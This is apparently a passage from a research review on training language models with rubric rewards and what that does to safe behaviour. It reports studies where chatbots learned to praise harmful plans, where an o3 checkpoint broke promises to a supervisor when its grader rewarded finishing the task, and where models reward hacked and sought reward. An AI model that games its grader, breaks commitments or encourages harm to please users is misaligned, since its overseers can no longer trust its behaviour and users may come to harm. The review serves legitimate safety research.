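Combinations are largely untested. The closest case is ProRubric with an extra criterion, where the combined gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains from regrouping and from the added criterion. Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to both dropout and changing rubrics, but tested neither pairing. Dropout may not combine well with RubricArmor. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged fewer than five criteria in the benchmark where the team counted them, and each criterion is meant to cover a separate requirement. Dropout has to keep at least three criteria, so it could hide only one or two, and one of those might be the criterion that blocks a known attack.

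## Does training on general rubrics preserve safe behaviour?

Many of the policies in these experiments were chat models that already refused some harmful requests. A policy can learn to write better medical answers and also become more likely to help with a phishing email. Rubrics for medical or writing tasks rarely have a reason to mention refusal. Better answers therefore don't show that safe behaviour has survived this kind of training, and researchers have seldom measured whether it does.

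### Checklist scores on safety comparisons

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested its checklist scores on the answer pairs in RewardBench's safety section. The scores favoured the better answer in 71.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Skywork's reward model favoured it in 93.0 percent, and ArmoRM, a smaller reward model, in 90.5 percent. The researchers call checklist scores "poorly aligned with Safety" and say they didn't design the method to replace safety training.

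The paper doesn't explain the low score, but a likely reason is that, for this test, a language model wrote each checklist from the request alone. If the request is for an email that tricks an office worker into revealing a password, the checklist might require the email to sound urgent and to ask for the password. A refusal fails both criteria, and it may also fail the universal criterion, which requires an answer to address the request directly. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards avoided this problem because the safety policy determined what kind of response a request should get before the grader saw any answer.

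The 71.4 percent measures the grader's accuracy, however, and is weak evidence about the policy. Viswanathan and colleagues removed toxic conversations from the training data, so the policy probably met few requests where refusing was the better response. None of their five benchmarks measured whether it refused less after training. Accuracy on answer pairs also predicts training results poorly. Skywork's model beat the checklists on RewardBench's harder chat pairs too, yet training with it produced a policy that was worse at following detailed instructions. The grader's low safety score is a good reason to test the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy became less safe.

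### Measuring the policy before and after

Few published studies measure refusals or harmful compliance before and after general rubric training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It trained a model with rubrics for good conduct. A language model wrote conversations that each test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 domains, and each conversation had its own criteria. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real, and the criteria require the model to retract the claim without inventing new citations.

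These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data. A baseline model used the same amount of compute on ordinary training data alone. The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the researchers limited the added conversations to health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with the baseline's 0.136.

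The most relevant result for general rubrics comes from a control in which Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but replaced the trait criteria with a generic reward for helpfulness and following instructions. The generic reward produced no significant improvement on any of 10 representative tests, while the trait criteria improved results on seven. So the generic reward didn't teach safer behaviour, even on conversations written to call for it. The control is weaker evidence on whether a general reward harms safe behaviour, because the baseline had also been through ordinary reinforcement learning and the generic reward applied to only 5% of the data.

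The trait-trained model was also more resistant to a harmful instruction. Telling the models to act as bad medical advisers lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336.

These results may depend heavily on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with their own conversations, but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

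### When the reward penalizes caution

Some general rewards work against safe behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with GRPO in three simulated chatbot settings: therapy, general advice and political questions. The grader predicted how satisfied the user would be with each answer. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted approval for a harmful plan or for their political views. One of these, an aspiring fashion model, asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot praised and encouraged the idea.

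The researchers then estimated which features of an answer went with a higher or lower reward. Cautious phrases and plain refusals such as "I cannot" lowered the reward in all three settings, and referring the user to a professional lowered it in the two advice settings. By contrast, the medical rubrics in earlier experiments rewarded telling users to see a doctor so readily that the advice became boilerplate.

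A policy could please these users without encouraging harm, because asking them questions also raised the reward in the advice settings. The estimates cover only the kinds of answers these policies wrote, and the grader gave one overall prediction without a rubric. But a rubric could create the same pressure through a criterion such as "the user feels supported".

Earlier safety training protected some of the policies. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no safety training, learned to encourage harmful behaviour far more than chat models of the same size did. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that GRPO can reinforce only what a policy already writes. If a policy almost never recommends smoking, training has few such answers to reward. They expect less protection when the policy doesn't write the training answers itself, as can happen with DPO, but they trained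 only with GRPO.

This protection can also fail. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved well for the first half of its therapy run, then became more harmful than the two smallest Qwen models. Larger models were safer than smaller ones in the therapy setting but more harmful in the other two. Neither the models' answers before training nor most safety benchmarks predicted which models would change. A developer who tests refusals only before rubric training could therefore miss the problem.

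### Rubrics for agents that use tools

*RUBAS* (June 2026) takes prompt-specific rubrics back to safety, for agents that can run searches, manage files and call other software. GPT-5.1 wrote 2,353 training tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 harmless, along with a rubric for each. The criteria fall under four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the criteria check |
|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | Which tools the agent calls, and in what order |
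| Argument safety | What information the agent passes to each tool |
| Response safety | Whether the final message to the user is safe |
| Helpfulness | Whether the agent completes legitimate tasks |

Programs check every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model judges. Persuasive wording is therefore much less likely to mislead the grader than it is with a medical rubric.

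An agent's score in each dimension is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so scores run from −1 to 1. The rubric reward is a weighted average of the four dimension scores. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files, and it deletes some without asking for confirmation. If it fails every tool-use criterion and meets all the others, equal weights give it a reward of (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Developers can mark a criterion as non-negotiable, but breaking it lowers only the score for its own dimension, so good scores elsewhere can still make up for it. Rubicon's veto is stricter because it cancels the whole reward.

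The researchers compared RUBAS with four other training methods. The "simple rules" reward checks only whether the agent refused and which tools it called, and the "safety classifier" reward is a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. DPO used pairs of answers ranked by the RUBAS reward, and imitation trained the model on safe examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Risk is the average score on four safety benchmarks, so lower is better, and tool use is a score for ordinary function calls.

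| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | GLM-4.7-Flash: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Simple rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | Failed | Failed |
| Safety classifier | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | Failed | Failed |
| DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
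| Imitation | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 65.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

"Failed" means the model broke down, usually by repeating itself or losing the ability to call tools. RUBAS was the only reinforcement learning method that worked on all three models. On Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7-Flash, its risk score was more than 8 points lower than the next-best working method's. On Qwen3-14B, it beat the simple rules by only 1.6 points, a gap that another training run might erase. DPO did much worse with the same rubric, so sampling new answers during training seems to matter as much as the criteria.

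RUBAS lowered the two Qwen models' tool-use scores by 3 to 4 points. The tool-use benchmark doesn't test whether an agent has started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is a real possibility when 85 percent of the training tasks are harmful.

The researchers also removed one dimension at a time on Qwen3-8B. The full method's safety score, 100 minus the risk, was 84.1. It fell to 72.1 without response safety and to 78.4 without tool-use safety. Removing argument safety raised the safety score to 90.3 but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8 points. Removing helpfulness also raised the safety score slightly and lowered the tool-use score by 2.1 points. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have dropped both dimensions and produced a less capable agent.

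RUBAS is good evidence that training on rubrics can teach a model to behave safely when the criteria include safety. It doesn't show how training on rubrics about medicine or writing affects refusals.

### Learning to please the grader

Tests of refusal are less informative if a policy has learned to infer what its grader rewards, since it may behave well in a test only because it predicts that good behaviour will score well. Researchers call this reward-seeking. The reward hacking described in earlier sections does not require such inference, because GRPO can reinforce a self-praising sentence even in a policy that has no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking policy would change its behaviour if it inferred that the grader rewarded something else.

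*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this change. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example.

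The conflict between the two authorities is essential. In early experiments the documents gave only one authority's preference, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers measure which side a model takes with

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here p is the share of answers that show a behaviour when the documents say that a grader rewards it and another authority prefers the opposite, and q is the share when these preferences are swapped. A positive gap (p − q) means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

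The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model can finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
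| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is the formula applied to the reported percentages. The documents mention honesty so often that both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, so the gap between the rates is more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding tests of neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model chose the grader's preferred style more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little. Deliberately training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a larger effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

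The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, studies why traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait spread or fade. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Guessing what the grader will reward can work on any task, whereas a trick suited to one kind of task earns reward only when that kind comes up. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate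 even when it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough.

Neither study isolates rubric rewards. The grader in the o3 documents gives verifiable rewards for code, and the framework concerns reinforcement learning in general. If the framework's prediction is right, large sets of prompt-specific rubrics such as RubricHub deserve attention because they make training more varied. But the policy normally has no access to the criteria, and predicting what a good rubric requires is much the same as predicting what the user needs. The two differ when the rubric omits something important or the grader is lenient. Researchers could test this by repeating the o3 experiment on checkpoints from a run trained with rubric rewards, using documents about a rubric grader.

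### Criteria that people can read

The best argument for rubrics on safety grounds is that developers can read and edit them. If a reward model favours harmful compliance, developers have to detect this from its scores, collect new comparisons and retrain it. With a rubric, they can search for criteria that a refusal would fail, or add one that rewards declining a dangerous request, as Viswanathan and colleagues added a criterion to stop their policy from writing overviews.

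*RUBAS* compared rubrics from three language models with a human-revised version on 200 tasks and found that the revised rubrics were generally stricter. The paper interprets this as a sign that models write some criteria too loosely. The comparison scored the same agent runs with each rubric, so it doesn't show that training on the stricter version would produce a safer agent.

People can't revise every rubric in a large training set, and meeting even a perfect criterion doesn't establish why a model met it. An honest model would satisfy a criterion that requires honesty, but so would a model that expects the grader to reward honesty. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards honesty, and 13 percent when they described one that rewards finishing the task.
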